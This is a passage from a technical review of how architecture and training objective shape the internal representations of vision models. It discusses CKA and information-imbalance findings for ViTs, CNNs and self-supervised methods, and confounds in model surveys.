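Raghu and colleagues traced the uniformity of ViTs largely to their residual, or skip, connections. At each block they compared the size of the skipped input with the size of what the block adds:

$$\frac{\|z_i\|}{\|f(z_i)\|}$$

A high ratio means that the representation passes through mostly unchanged. The ratios were much higher in the ViT than in the ResNet-50, and they shifted abruptly halfway through the ViT. In the first half, the class token changed little while the patch tokens changed a lot, and in the second half this reversed.

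*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) tested the role of skip connections by training ViTs without the skip connections in one block. Layers before that block then had very little similarity to layers after it, and accuracy fell by 4% when the block was in the middle of the network. High CKA between a ViT's layers may therefore partly reflect content that the skip connections carry forward. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) gives the same caution and adds that two layers can have high CKA while encoding different features.

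Skip connections also help explain why a ViT preserves location. In the ViT's final block, a patch token from the interior of the image was most similar to the input patch at the same place, while positions in the ResNet's last layer were similar to a broad area of the input. The ViT's later attention layers gather information from the whole image, but the skip connections keep adding back each token's own content.

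The way each model classifies also contributes to this difference, as well as attention. The ResNet averages all positions before classifying, whereas the standard ViT classifies from its class token. When Raghu and colleagues trained a ViT to classify from the average of its patch tokens instead, its final tokens were much less tied to their locations. A linear classifier given just one of these tokens was about as accurate as one given the average of all of them. With single patch tokens from the standard ViT, a linear classifier performed poorly.

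Wu and colleagues averaged the patch tokens of every ViT in their survey. In the ViT that Raghu and colleagues trained with a class token, a classifier using this average was about as accurate as one using the class token until the last several layers, where it stopped improving. Averaging the patch tokens of such a model therefore gives a vector that the model was not trained to classify from, whereas a supervised ResNet's classifier takes the average as its input. This mismatch could account for part of the gap between supervised CNNs and supervised ViTs.

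Raghu and colleagues also looked briefly at MLP-Mixer, which cuts the image into patches like a ViT but mixes them with fully connected layers instead of attention. Its pattern of similarities was closer to a ViT's than to a ResNet's. Hwang and colleagues likewise found two attention-free patch models in a cluster with plain ViTs. Patches, constant width and skip connections may therefore explain similarities that seem to come from attention.

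### Smooth and uneven changes with depth

*Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* (Jacobs, Fel and colleagues, 2025) later refined the picture of a uniform ViT. It compared each token with itself at other layers and found that the layers form a few phases, each a run of similar layers. To test whether layers in a phase also perform similar computations, the researchers trained replacement networks that apply two or three blocks repeatedly and reproduce the original's activations at every layer. For the Base version of DINOv2, a replacement with three repeated blocks reached 83.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 84.5% for the original. Swapping layers within a phase preserved accuracy, but swapping layers between phases destroyed it.

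Jacobs and colleagues also confirmed that patch tokens settle earlier, while the class token turns sharply near the end of the network. But they found that the similarity between layers depends on training as well as architecture. It rose when they used more stochastic depth, a regularisation method that skips layers at random during training.

Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, asked whether different networks pass through the same intermediate stages. Their measure, information imbalance, uses only nearest neighbours. For each image, they find its nearest neighbour in representation $A$ and look up that neighbour's rank in representation $B$:

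$$\Delta(A \to B) \approx \frac{2}{N}\,\big\langle r^B \mid r^A = 1 \big\rangle$$

where $N$ is the number of images and the brackets denote an average. The result is close to 0 if nearest neighbours in $A$ are also nearest in $B$, and 1 if $A$ provides no information about neighbours in $B$. With the 10,000 images that they used, an average rank of 1,000 gives 0.2. The measure has a direction, so $A$ can predict $B$ better than $B$ predicts $A$.

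The comparison covered four large models: a ViT and a ConvNeXt trained as classifiers, DINOv2, and iGPT, a Transformer that learns by predicting the next pixel. In general, layers at similar relative depths matched best, early with early and late with late. The exception was iGPT. Its layers were so alike that a given layer of another model predicted all of them almost equally well. iGPT's layers were closest to the early layers of the other models.

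The representations in the ViT and DINOv2 changed smoothly from layer to layer, while those in ConvNeXt changed unevenly. For example, the imbalance between ConvNeXt's middle layer and its neighbours was about 0.2 at layer 5, rose to 0.3 at layer 6, then fell below 0.2 at layer 7. The standard deviation of such steps was at least 0.1 in ConvNeXt and below 0.05 in the other models. Using more images did not remove the unevenness.

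Mahaut and Baroni suggest that the locality of convolution may be the cause, but it is probably not the whole explanation. Their appendix includes a ConvNeXt trained with DINOv3 (the successor to DINOv2) and a ConvNeXt V2, which adds a normalisation step and was trained by masked reconstruction. Both were markedly smoother than the supervised ConvNeXts, though still less smooth than the Transformers. The training method, the amount of data or the normalisation must therefore contribute.

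The evidence that ConvNeXt's layers specialise in different classes is also weaker than it looks. Mahaut and Baroni trained a separate detector for each ImageNet class at each layer, and for some classes the accuracy jumped between 50% and 100% from layer to layer. But they trained on the validation set, which has 50 images per class, and tested on a tenth of it. With only about five test images per class, large swings would be likely by chance. Noise can't explain all of the difference, because the ViT and iGPT had smoother curves on the same test. But ConvNeXt's accuracy also rose much more smoothly when one classifier handled all the classes of a dataset.

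### What remains at the last layers

Mahaut and Baroni's late-layer results show only a weak effect of architecture. The imbalance was at most 0.4 when DINOv2's late layer predicted the ViT's layers, and about 0.6 in the opposite direction. Between DINOv2 and ConvNeXt, it was about 0.5 in both directions. Averaged over the two directions, DINOv2 was so about as far from the other Transformer as from the CNN. These are approximate readings from one model of each kind, and the models also differ in size and training data.

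The models divided differently in what their late layers retained. Mahaut and Baroni scored images for edge density, colour warmth and texture complexity, then formed nine groups from the images with high, middle and low values of each. In the early layers of all four models, more than 48% of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared its group, compared with 15.2% by chance. In the late layers, this share fell significantly in both classifiers, the ViT and ConvNeXt, but remained high in DINOv2 and iGPT. The classifiers therefore retained less information about low-level image statistics, whether they used attention or convolution.

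In other comparisons, the architectures diverge most in their deeper layers. In *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026), for example, CNNs and Transformers predicted brain recordings equally well in their early and intermediate layers and differed only in deeper ones.

State-space models scan an image's patches in sequence and update a hidden state at each step, which lets them combine information from distant patches without comparing every pair. *Norm or Direction?* (Yu and Park, 2026) compares the smallest version of one such model, VMamba, with MambaOut, which replaces the scan with 7×7 convolution. Both models shrink their feature maps in four stages, average over positions at the end, and classify ImageNet almost equally well (81.3% and 81.5%).

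Their CKA was high in the early stages but low in the final one. VMamba's last blocks also differed from its own earlier blocks, whereas the convolutional model's blocks stayed similar throughout. Mahaut and Baroni found the opposite contrast, so uneven change with depth is not a general property of convolution.

Yu and Park traced the difference to how the final feature maps encode the class. In MambaOut, the longest feature vectors lay on the main object and carried most of the class information. In VMamba, the longest vectors often lay in the background, and the class depended more on the direction of each vector. When Yu and Park scaled every vector to the same length and classified from one position at a time, average accuracy was 52.5% for VMamba and 31.5% for MambaOut.

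VMamba's long background vectors appear in the layers that surveys compare. They remained when Yu and Park removed the state-space scan and retrained the model, so something else in the design or training must contribute to them. One pair of models is not enough to identify what that is, or to show whether state-space models would form a family of their own.

How much of the difference is visible also depends on the images. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) compared VGG-19, a CNN, with three Transformers: DINOv2, iGPT and the image encoder of CLIP. It scored each pair of models at their best-matching layers, using one minus the information imbalance, so higher scores mean more similar neighbourhoods. On simple synthetic textures, the Transformers agreed with one another but hardly at all with VGG-19. Agreement with VGG-19 rose to about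 0.5 on photographs of textures and 0.75 on photographs of objects.

If this pattern is general, surveys that use ImageNet photographs may miss much of architecture's effect. That conflicts with Ciernik and colleagues' suggestion that ImageNet allows models to differ unusually widely, although they were comparing it with narrower sets of photographs. De Paolis and colleagues conclude that architecture may drive how models represent textures, but their only CNN, VGG-19, was also their only model trained to predict class labels, and it lacks skip connections as well as attention. Their result is therefore stronger evidence that object photographs can hide differences between models than that convolution causes those differences.

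### Untrained networks

A network's architecture affects its output before training starts, so trained models of one family could resemble each other partly because they started out similar. *To Align or Not To Align* (Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić, 2026) measured this by listing each image's ten nearest neighbours in two networks and counting how many appear in both lists.

| Vision networks compared | Average share of neighbours in common |
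|---|---|
| Same architecture, different random weights | 0.83 |
| Different families, both untrained | 0.54 |
| Trained and untrained | 0.19 |

An untrained network therefore already has a geometry typical of its architecture, but training replaces most of it, so the similarity between trained models of one family can't simply be left over from initialisation.

The geometry a family has before training could still influence the geometry it has afterwards. Across 21 pairs of families, those that overlapped more before training tended to overlap more after it, with a correlation of 0.69. This is suggestive, but the pairs are not independent because they share members, and families with similar architectures may also have had similar training. Gröger and colleagues did not design this comparison to test convolution against attention.

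Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) reached a different result in *The Platonic Defense*. They compared eight varied models using a version of CKA restricted to nearest neighbours. The trained models showed substantial similarity, but untrained versions of the same architectures scored below 0.01. The researchers conclude that the similarity comes from learning rather than architecture. The comparable figure from Gröger and colleagues, also for different architectures, is 0.54. Differences in measures and models may explain some of the gap, but it is too large to dismiss.

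The effect of initialisation can last through training in early layers. According to *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024), the first layer of a trained ResNet can have a CKA of nearly 1 with its random starting state. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) found that an untrained CNN matched activity in the first visual area of the human brain better than a trained one. It attributes this to local connectivity, pooling and the ReLU, and the result held after the batch normalisation was recalibrated. But both correlations were tiny (0.053 and 0.022), and neither study shows that such structure lasts until the penultimate layer.

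ViTs also seem to be uniform across depth before training. Jacobs and colleagues could use repeated blocks to reproduce untrained ViTs even more accurately than trained ones. Removing the skip connections from an untrained ViT reduced this accuracy only slightly, so they can't be the only source of the uniformity.

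## What the training objective does to a representation

Researchers can isolate the effect of the training objective by keeping the architecture fixed and changing only the objective. In ResNets, the objective affects the last few layers most, and these are the layers that surveys compare. Some self-supervised methods also differ from one another more than they differ from supervised training, so self-supervised models may not share a single kind of representation.

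### What each objective rewards

| Objective | What lowers the loss | What the network can lose without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Making the classes easy to separate | Differences between images of one class |
| View matching | Similar outputs for two views of an image, without collapse | Whatever the augmentations change, such as colour or framing |
| Masked reconstruction | Accurate pixels in the hidden patches | Anything that does not help to predict those pixels |

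A classifier can separate classes without packing each one tightly together, but in practice training does pull the images of a class towards each other. Kuoch, Chou and colleagues, in *Probing Biological and Artificial Neural Networks with Task-dependent Neural Manifolds*, measured this in ten ResNet-50s, three trained with labels and seven without. Their test images showed 64 objects at varying sizes, positions and rotations. All the images of one kind of object form a cloud of points in the representation, and smaller clouds are easier to separate. If $R$ is a cloud's radius and $D$ the number of directions it spreads in, the efficiency of the representation for classification is roughly

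$$\alpha \approx \frac{1 + R^{-2}}{D}$$

With $D = 10$, for example, halving the radius from 1 to 0.5 raises $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.5. In the later layers, the supervised networks had smaller clouds and higher $\alpha$. The clouds in the self-supervised networks were larger but more aligned, meaning different kinds of objects varied in similar directions.

Gwilliam and Shrivastava (2022), in *Beyond Supervised vs. Unsupervised*, used a simpler method and also found that supervised features group more strongly by class. They ran k-means with 1,000 clusters on ImageNet features and matched each cluster to one class. For a supervised ResNet-50, 59% of images fell into the cluster for their own class, compared with 26% to 38% for six self-supervised ResNet-50s.

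As a side effect, view matching can remove useful information from a representation. *The Geometry of Projection Heads* (Chaudhry, 2026) gives the example of telling cat breeds apart by coat colour. If training randomly changes the colours of each view and rewards identical outputs, it pushes the network to discard colour information, which makes the breeds harder to distinguish.

Gwilliam and Shrivastava tested for this by using CKA to compare each network's features for original images with its features for altered copies. The self-supervised networks were largely insensitive to the changes used in their training, including colour changes and blurring, though SwAV and DeepCluster (another clustering method) were somewhat less so. They warn that such networks will do badly when colour is critical, as in identifying birds. On a dataset of North American birds, a nearest-neighbour classifier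 reached 43% accuracy with supervised features and at most 22% with self-supervised ones. But four of the six self-supervised networks beat the supervised one on flowers, where colour should matter too. ImageNet has dozens of bird classes, so its labels may explain much of the supervised network's advantage on birds.

Masked reconstruction gives a network no reason to ignore colour or position, because it needs both to fill in missing pixels. In *Objectives Matter*, Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator to recreate pictures from a ViT's final representation. Features that stay the same across the generated pictures must come from the representation, while features that vary are probably missing from it. Objects faced either way when the representation came from a view-matching model, but always faced the same way as in the original when it came from MAE, a masked-reconstruction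 model. MAE had therefore kept their orientation.

The objective can also change how a Transformer distributes its attention. According to *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review of DINO, the attention maps of a DINO-trained ViT follow the outlines of objects better than those of a supervised ViT. The overlap with hand-drawn outlines was 45.9 for DINO and 27.3 for the supervised model, where 100 is a perfect match.

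### SimCLR and supervised ResNets, layer by layer

Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021), in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, trained three ResNet-50s with SimCLR and three with labels, all on CIFAR-10, and compared their layers using linear CKA. Representations were similar across the two methods in the early and intermediate layers but diverged rapidly in the last group of blocks.

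Although the two kinds of network had similar representations in their middle layers, the corrections that the ResNet blocks add to their inputs were quite different beyond the earliest layers. Only the sums of the inputs and corrections were alike. Grigg and colleagues conclude that the two methods reach similar representations by dissimilar means. Some of the similarity could also come from the early layers, which were alike anyway, because skip connections carry their content forward.

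Grigg and colleagues studied the last layers by comparing a network's representations of two randomly altered copies of the test images. In SimCLR, the two representations became more alike with depth, especially near the end. The supervised network's copies had weaker alterations, yet their representations became less alike until the last group of blocks, where the similarity rose slightly. Learning to classify therefore did not make the network insensitive to such changes.

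With depth, SimCLR's representations moved steadily towards a geometry in which all images of a class coincide, although SimCLR never used the labels. The supervised network's representations moved towards it much faster in the last group of blocks. A linear classifier became more accurate with depth in both networks, even as their geometries diverged.

These experiments used small images from ten classes, and the training differed in more than the loss. The SimCLR networks trained for 1,300 passes over the data with strong augmentation, while the supervised networks trained for 300 passes with weaker augmentation. Gwilliam and Shrivastava later found the same pattern on ImageNet with six self-supervised methods, so it is not limited to CIFAR-10 or SimCLR.

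A more recent experiment separates the use of labels from the form of the loss. Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025), in *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, trained ResNet-50s with four losses:

- The contrastive loss is a variant of SimCLR's.
- The negatives-only loss is the same, except that it uses labels to avoid pushing away images of the same class.
- The supervised contrastive loss uses labels to pull all images of a class together.
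- Cross-entropy is ordinary classification.

After 1,000 passes over Tiny-ImageNet, the contrastive network, which was trained without labels, had a CKA of 0.87 with the negatives-only network and 0.043 with the supervised contrastive network, although both of those used labels. Its CKA with the cross-entropy network fell between these values.

The batch size helps explain this. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes and each batch held 1,024 images, so an image shared its class with about five others. Leaving those five out of more than a thousand counterexamples hardly changes the loss, but pulling same-class images together changes it a great deal. Luthra and colleagues proved that the gap between the contrastive and negatives-only networks should shrink as the number of classes grows, and they found the same in their experiments. The proof assumes both networks start from the same weights and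 train on the same batches, which probably makes them more alike than two independent checkpoints. The similarity also declined when training continued well beyond 1,000 passes.

"Trained with labels" is therefore too coarse a description to define a model family. The relevant distinction is whether the loss pulls different images of the same class together.

### Do self-supervised methods agree with one another?

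Gwilliam and Shrivastava compared published ResNet-50 checkpoints on 10,000 ImageNet images. In the last layer, the supervised network was more similar to DeepCluster than MoCo was to Barlow Twins. They concluded that no single method can stand for self-supervised learning as a whole.

DeepCluster's position makes sense given how it trains. It clusters the images, treats the cluster numbers as labels, and trains the network to predict them with a cross-entropy loss. The labels are artificial, but the loss has the same form as in classification, so it also pulls together the representations of different images that share a label.

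Garrido, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the Duality Between Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared SimCLR with VICReg, a method that, like Barlow Twins, penalises features for varying together. Although SimCLR separates images and VICReg separates features, the two penalties are closely related. Let $Z$ be the matrix of outputs for a batch, with a row for each image and a column for each feature. Then

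$$\|ZZ^\top\|_F^2 = \|Z^\top Z\|_F^2$$

For a matrix $Z$ with one row per image and one column per feature, the squared entries of $ZZ^\top$ and $Z^\top Z$ have the same sum. This identity gives linear CKA its two forms. The off-diagonal entries of $ZZ^\top$ are the similarities between different images, and those of $Z^\top Z$ show how different features vary together. Since the totals are equal, the sums of the squared off-diagonal entries can differ only as much as the sums of the squared diagonal entries do. The diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the rows and columns of $Z$. If training fixed all these lengths, reducing the penalty on one matrix's squared off-diagonal entries would reduce the penalty on the other's by the same amount.

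SimCLR's loss does not fit this exactly, because it penalises the similarities rather than their squares. But a version that penalised absolute values was about as accurate on ImageNet (68.7% against 68.6%), so the distinction seems to matter little in practice.

Garrido and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with SimCLR, VICReg and two intermediate losses. With its original settings, SimCLR was less accurate than VICReg, but tuning its learning rate and temperature closed the gap. CKA between networks trained by different methods was about as high as CKA between networks trained by the same method.

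| | Gwilliam and Shrivastava | Garrido and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Published checkpoints | Trained for the study |
| Methods | SimCLR, MoCo, SwAV, DeepCluster, Barlow Twins, SimSiam | SimCLR, VICReg and two intermediates |
| Augmentations | Each method's own | The same for all |
| Passes over the data | 100 to 1,000 | 100 |
| Accuracy | Uneven | Matched |
| Last-layer similarity | Low for some pairs | High for all pairs |

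Garrido and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the published checkpoints' different augmentations and projection heads. Gwilliam and Shrivastava's own checks support this. SwAV with its usual batch size and cropping was more similar to DeepCluster with the same settings than to SwAV with small batches. Training length mattered much less. SimCLR networks trained for 100 to 1,000 passes through the data were more similar to one another than to networks trained with any other method.

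This probably explains much of the gap between MoCo and Barlow Twins. MoCo's loss is the same type as SimCLR's, and Barlow Twins is close to VICReg, so their losses alone should not produce very different representations. The explanation is less certain for the other methods, because SimCLR is the only one both studies included. Garrido and colleagues trained no clustering or self-distillation methods, and they compared only runs with equal accuracy, which may have made agreement more likely.

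The two studies also answer different questions. Garrido and colleagues show that some losses have nearly the same effect when everything else is equal. Gwilliam and Shrivastava deliberately did not standardise the training, arguing that any common setting would favour some methods. Their result describes the models people download, which are also the models in the large surveys. A difference between two self-supervised checkpoints in such a survey could therefore come from cropping as easily as from the objective.

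### Masked models and view-matching models

The difference between masked reconstruction and view matching is harder to attribute to tuning. Shekhar and colleagues compared DINO, MoCo-v3 (the version of MoCo for Transformers) and MAE, all trained on ImageNet with the same Base-size ViT architecture. DINO and MoCo-v3 had very similar representations except in the last three of the twelve blocks. MAE differed from both, starting in the early layers. The first quarter of its layers resembled the first half of the layers in the other two, and its remaining layers resembled their second half. The attention and normalisation layers differed most.

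Masking alone does not seem to explain why MAE's representations differ from those of DINO and MoCo-v3. Shekhar and colleagues tested Masked Siamese Networks, a method that hides image patches but trains by matching views instead of reconstructing pixels. Its representations were closer to DINO's and MoCo-v3's than to MAE's.

The models also store different information in their final layer:

| | DINO | MoCo-v3 | MAE |
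|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on the last layer (%) | 77.8 | 76.3 | 67.7 |
| Linear classifier on all layers (%) | 77.2 | 75.8 | 70.1 |
| Detecting small objects (average precision) | 17.6 | 15.5 | 18.7 |
| Detecting large objects (average precision) | 40.8 | 40.2 | 39.9 |

MAE spreads class information over several layers, so a classifier does better when it uses all of them. In the other two models, the last layer holds nearly everything a linear classifier can use. MAE was better at detecting small objects, which depends on fine spatial detail, but the DINO model in this comparison was trained without small crops. Standard DINO, which is trained with them, detected objects better than MAE overall, so a view-matching model can also retain considerable spatial detail if its training views are suited to it.

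Fine-tuning MAE with labels made its representations highly similar to those of a MoCo-v3 that had not been fine-tuned. MAE also stopped encoding which way objects faced. This suggests that a supervised ViT can be closer to a view-matching ViT than a masked model is, although the supervised network here started as an MAE and was not trained from scratch.

Shekhar and colleagues also found that a CNN and a ViT that both learned by view matching were consistently more similar than a view-matching ViT and a masked ViT. But at similar depths, a CNN and a ViT that both learned by reconstruction were only about as similar as two ViTs with different objectives. The comparison at similar depths is the relevant one for surveys, because they compare models' final layers with each other.

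The choice of token affects how large the gap looks. Class information accumulates in the class token in the last blocks of MoCo-v3, but not in MAE. The two models differed less in how well their other tokens separated classes. This fits the earlier finding in *Teaching Matters* that MAE resembles DINO and MoCo in its patch tokens but not in its class token.

Some newer models fit neither category. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) notes that several frameworks train the class token by matching views and the patch tokens by predicting masked content. A survey might place such a model with DINO if it uses the class token, or nearer to MAE if it averages the patch tokens.

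### The projector and distance from the loss

Most view-matching methods, including the five standard ones that *Radial Basis Function Networks as Projection Heads in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) covers, train with a projection head, or projector. Users discard the projector after training, but it can be very large. The largest ones that Garrido and colleagues used had 151 million parameters, more than six times as many as a ResNet-50. Replacing a small projector with a larger one raised VICReg's accuracy by about four percentage points, even though accuracy was measured on the features before the projector.

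Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *Guillotine Regularization*, measured the effect of discarding the projector. They attached the same kind of three-layer projector to ResNet-50s trained by several methods and fitted a linear classifier at each layer. For self-supervised networks, ImageNet accuracy was up to 30 percentage points higher before the projector than at its output. For a supervised network, accuracy was higher at the output.

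Chaudhry explains how a projector can protect the features beneath it. If the projector is a single linear layer $W$, the similarity that enters the loss is

$$(Wz_i)^\top (Wz_j) = z_i^\top (W^\top W)\, z_j$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the features of two views. Suppose the features have one coordinate for shape and one for colour, and two views of a cat have the codes (2, 1) and (2, −1). A projector with $W = (1, 0)$ gives both views the output 2. The views now match perfectly, yet the features still record the colour. Chaudhry extends the argument to nonlinear projectors, which can remove different directions for different images.

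A projector that can absorb all the invariance does not necessarily do so. Gwilliam and Shrivastava found that features taken from before the projector were still strongly insensitive to colour changes. Grigg and colleagues also saw invariance build up inside the ResNet, but they found that the match with the class structure dropped after the projector's first layer, which suggests that the projector took on some of the specialisation.

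Because of the projector, the layer that surveys extract is further from the loss in a view-matching model than in an ordinary classifier. Layers near the loss tend to be more specialised for the training task, so some of the difference between supervised and self-supervised models may reflect this distance. Ciernik and colleagues raise this possibility to explain why self-supervised models behaved differently in their survey.

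Bordes and colleagues' experiments show that distance from the loss matters in supervised networks too. They trained one network to predict the rotation of rendered objects. Rotation was easiest to read from the last layer, but the position of the light was easiest to read three to five layers earlier. They also trained a supervised ResNet-50 with a head on 250 ImageNet classes. The best layer was in the head for new images of those classes, but just before the head for classes the network had not trained on. A supervised network therefore looks more general when read further from the loss.

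Changing what lies between a layer and the loss can also change the features the layer learns. *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* (2025) added a head to supervised training on CIFAR-100 and restricted how much information could pass through it. This raised the accuracy of the features before the head from 71.9% to as much as 72.9%. The effect is small and comes from a single comparison.

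Distance from the loss is unlikely to explain the whole gap between supervised and self-supervised models. Luthra and colleagues gave all their networks the same two-layer projector, so the contrastive and supervised contrastive networks were equally far from their losses, yet the CKA between them was only 0.043. Users of MAE discard the decoder that rebuilds the pixels, which is the part of the network nearest the loss, yet MAE remains quite unlike DINO. But distance could contribute to the self-supervised cluster that Wu and colleagues reported, since its members all trained with a head that the survey left out.

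A direct test would be to train a supervised ResNet-50 with a SimCLR-style projector and compare it with SimCLR at the layer before the projector. Bordes and colleagues trained networks of this kind but compared their accuracy, not their geometry. With public checkpoints, researchers could instead compare each self-supervised model with several late layers of a supervised one. If similarity were substantially higher a few layers before the end of the supervised model, distance from the loss would account for part of the gap.

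## Separating architecture from training objective

Architecture and training objective both affect representations, but the surveys differ on which has the larger effect. Public checkpoints are poor evidence on this question because the two choices rarely vary independently. Most classic CNNs were trained on labels, and developers usually tried new objectives on only one or two standard architectures. Because of this confounding, a difference between two families can have several causes, and adding more models of the same kinds won't separate them.

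### How the 35 models are distributed

According to Wu and colleagues, architecture and objective in their sample "vary systematically while other factors are held fixed". Counting the models by both choices shows how uneven the variation is:

| Architecture | Labels | View matching | Masked reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic CNN | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Swin | 4 | 0 | 0 |
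| Plain ViT | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The sample has no models for five of the 12 combinations of architecture and training objective. None of its hybrids is self-supervised, so every hybrid differs from a self-supervised plain ViT or ResNet in both architecture and training objective. None of its convolutional networks was trained by masked reconstruction.

Even where both supervised and self-supervised models are present, their architectures seldom match. Pairing each supervised CNN with each self-supervised one gives 56 pairs, but all four self-supervised CNNs are ResNet-50s, so only four pairs share an exact architecture. Another 32 pairs compare a VGG with a ResNet-50. Among plain ViTs, five of the 20 pairs match in both model size and patch width. Across the whole sample, nine of the 234 pairs of a supervised and a self-supervised model share an exact architecture.

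Comparisons across architectures have a similar problem, because only three of the 20 pairings of a self-supervised CNN with a self-supervised ViT share a method (two use DINO and one uses MoCo). Only one of those three, the DINO ResNet-50 and the small DINO ViT, also has networks of similar size. The other two include a Base ViT, which is more than three times as large as a ResNet-50.

The survey's separation of supervised from self-supervised CNNs is an average over pairs that mostly differ in architecture too, so it isolates the effect of the training objective less well than it seems to. Architecture differences are less of a problem for the grouping of self-supervised ResNets with self-supervised ViTs, because the sample includes a supervised ResNet-50 that the self-supervised ResNets could have grouped with instead.

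The sample also allows a full 2-by-2 comparison of architecture and training objective, because it includes a ResNet-50 and a small ViT, each trained both with labels and with DINO. Wu and colleagues already have the six pairwise similarities among these four networks for every measure. Replacing the small ViT with the Base ViT gives two more 2-by-2 comparisons, one with DINO and one with MoCo. Reporting all three would require no new computation, but they all depend on the same supervised ResNet-50 checkpoint.

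### Other differences between the families

The training recipe is probably the most important of the remaining confounds. In the attack study by Hwang and colleagues, it made a large difference even within one architecture, and models in the same family tend to share a recipe. Supervised ViTs, for example, need heavier augmentation and regularisation than classic CNNs when trained on ImageNet alone. Wu and colleagues took their weights from two software libraries, a model hub and the developers' own repositories, but do not list which source supplied which model. This matters because one of those libraries, torchvision, offers both older and newer weights for the supervised ResNet-50.

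Model age also varies with family. The supervised CNN designs date from 2012 to 2015, and the other models date from 2020 to 2022, although the self-supervised CNNs reuse the older ResNet-50 architecture. A split between old and new training practice would therefore look much like a split between supervised CNNs and the other models. Age can't explain the whole fused tree, because supervised ViTs are about as old as self-supervised ones and still formed their own cluster, but it could contribute to the distance between the supervised and self-supervised ResNets.

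Some models are related through shared code or weights. SwAV and DINO have the same lead author, and both train on small crops alongside large ones, so their ResNets may be similar because of the cropping as well as the objective. Shared weights create a stronger link. *MOSAIC* (Chanda and Madiraju, 2026) compares models that analyse microscope slides of tissue, and two of its six slide-level models take their input from the same pretrained image encoder. Those two would probably resemble each other even if their own architectures and objectives had little in common.

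Width, the number of units in the layer, is a confound too because it inflates CKA when images are few, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić stress in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). AlexNet and the VGGs have 4,096 units in the penultimate layer, while many of the ViTs and hybrids have 768. If all units were independent and equally variable, the expected CKA between two unrelated representations would be:

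| Images | Two layers of 4,096 units | Two layers of 768 units |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (ImageNet validation) | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 (CIFAR test set) | 0.29 | 0.07 |

These values are probably too high for real layers. Width is unlikely to have distorted the ImageNet results much, but it is a bigger concern for the CIFAR results.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić correct for similarity that arises by chance. They shuffle the order of one network's images many times and recompute the similarity score each time. They then set any original score below a high percentile of the shuffled scores to zero and rescale the rest so that the maximum stays at 1. They also warn against comparing two models by their best-matching layers, because deeper networks have more pairs of layers and so more chances of a high score. This correction doesn't separate the effect of architecture from the effects of anything that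 varies with it.

Training data is the last major confound. Wu and colleagues restricted their sample to models trained on ImageNet-1k to avoid it, but Swin-Large may be an exception. Its developers released weights that they had pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a collection about eleven times larger, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. Wu and colleagues do not specify which Swin-Large checkpoint they used. Repeating the clustering without Swin-Large would show whether including it affects the result.

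Training objective and data overlap much more in the survey by Ciernik and colleagues, who warn about this themselves. None of their 14 image-text models were trained on ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k. All 14 are among the 18 models trained on the largest datasets, and only image-text models were trained on the very largest. All nine models trained on ImageNet-21k are supervised. The 37 models trained on ImageNet-1k avoid this problem, but they only allow a comparison of supervised with self-supervised training.

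### Matched pairs, crossed designs and regression

The simplest remedy is to compare two networks that differ in only one respect. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) extends this idea to 25 ResNet-50s that learned different visual tasks from the same images. These comparisons give a clear answer for the architecture or objective held fixed, but the answer may not apply to others. For example, an objective could change a ResNet much more than a ViT.

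A crossed design trains every architecture with every objective to test whether the effect of one depends on the other. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) used a similar approach to study model size, amount of training and type of image. It varied all three in a family of DINOv3 vision transformers and compared the models with human brain activity. Each factor affected the match on its own, and the factors also interacted. Varying one factor at a time from a single starting point would have missed those interactions. The study used only Transformers and one self-supervised method, so it does not compare architecture types or objectives.

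When researchers can't train new models, they can try to separate the factors statistically. One way is to fit a regression to the similarity $s_{ij}$ of every pair of models:

$$s_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A_{ij} + \beta_2 O_{ij} + \beta_3 A_{ij} O_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is 1 if models $i$ and $j$ share an architecture and 0 otherwise, $O_{ij}$ does the same for the objective, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever the regression leaves unexplained. Suppose the average similarities were as follows (these numbers are invented):

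| | Different objective | Same objective |
|---|---|---|
| Different architecture | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Same architecture | 0.55 | 0.85 |

The baseline similarity $\beta_0$ is 0.40. Sharing only an architecture adds 0.15, and sharing only an objective adds 0.10. Models that share both have a similarity of 0.85. The baseline and the two separate effects add up to 0.65, so the interaction $\beta_3$ is 0.20. Architecture therefore has no single effect, since sharing one raises similarity by 0.15 when the objectives differ and by 0.35 when they match.

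Comparing simple averages can give a much worse answer. Suppose that 90% of the pairs with the same architecture also share an objective, while 10% of the pairs with different architectures do. The averages are then 0.82 and 0.41, so the apparent effect of architecture is 0.41. This is larger than either true effect because it includes much of the effect of the objective.

Regression corrects for this only if the sample has enough pairs of each kind and the pairs within each kind are reasonably alike. Without the hybrids, Wu and colleagues' sample has 27 models and 351 pairs. If all self-supervised methods count as one objective, 113 of these pairs share both architecture type and objective, but 91 of the 113 are pairs of supervised CNNs, including 28 pairs of VGGs. The estimated interaction would therefore mostly reflect how similar the older CNNs are to one another. Averaging within each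 family before fitting the regression would reduce this imbalance, but it wouldn't add data for the combinations of architecture and objective that have no models.

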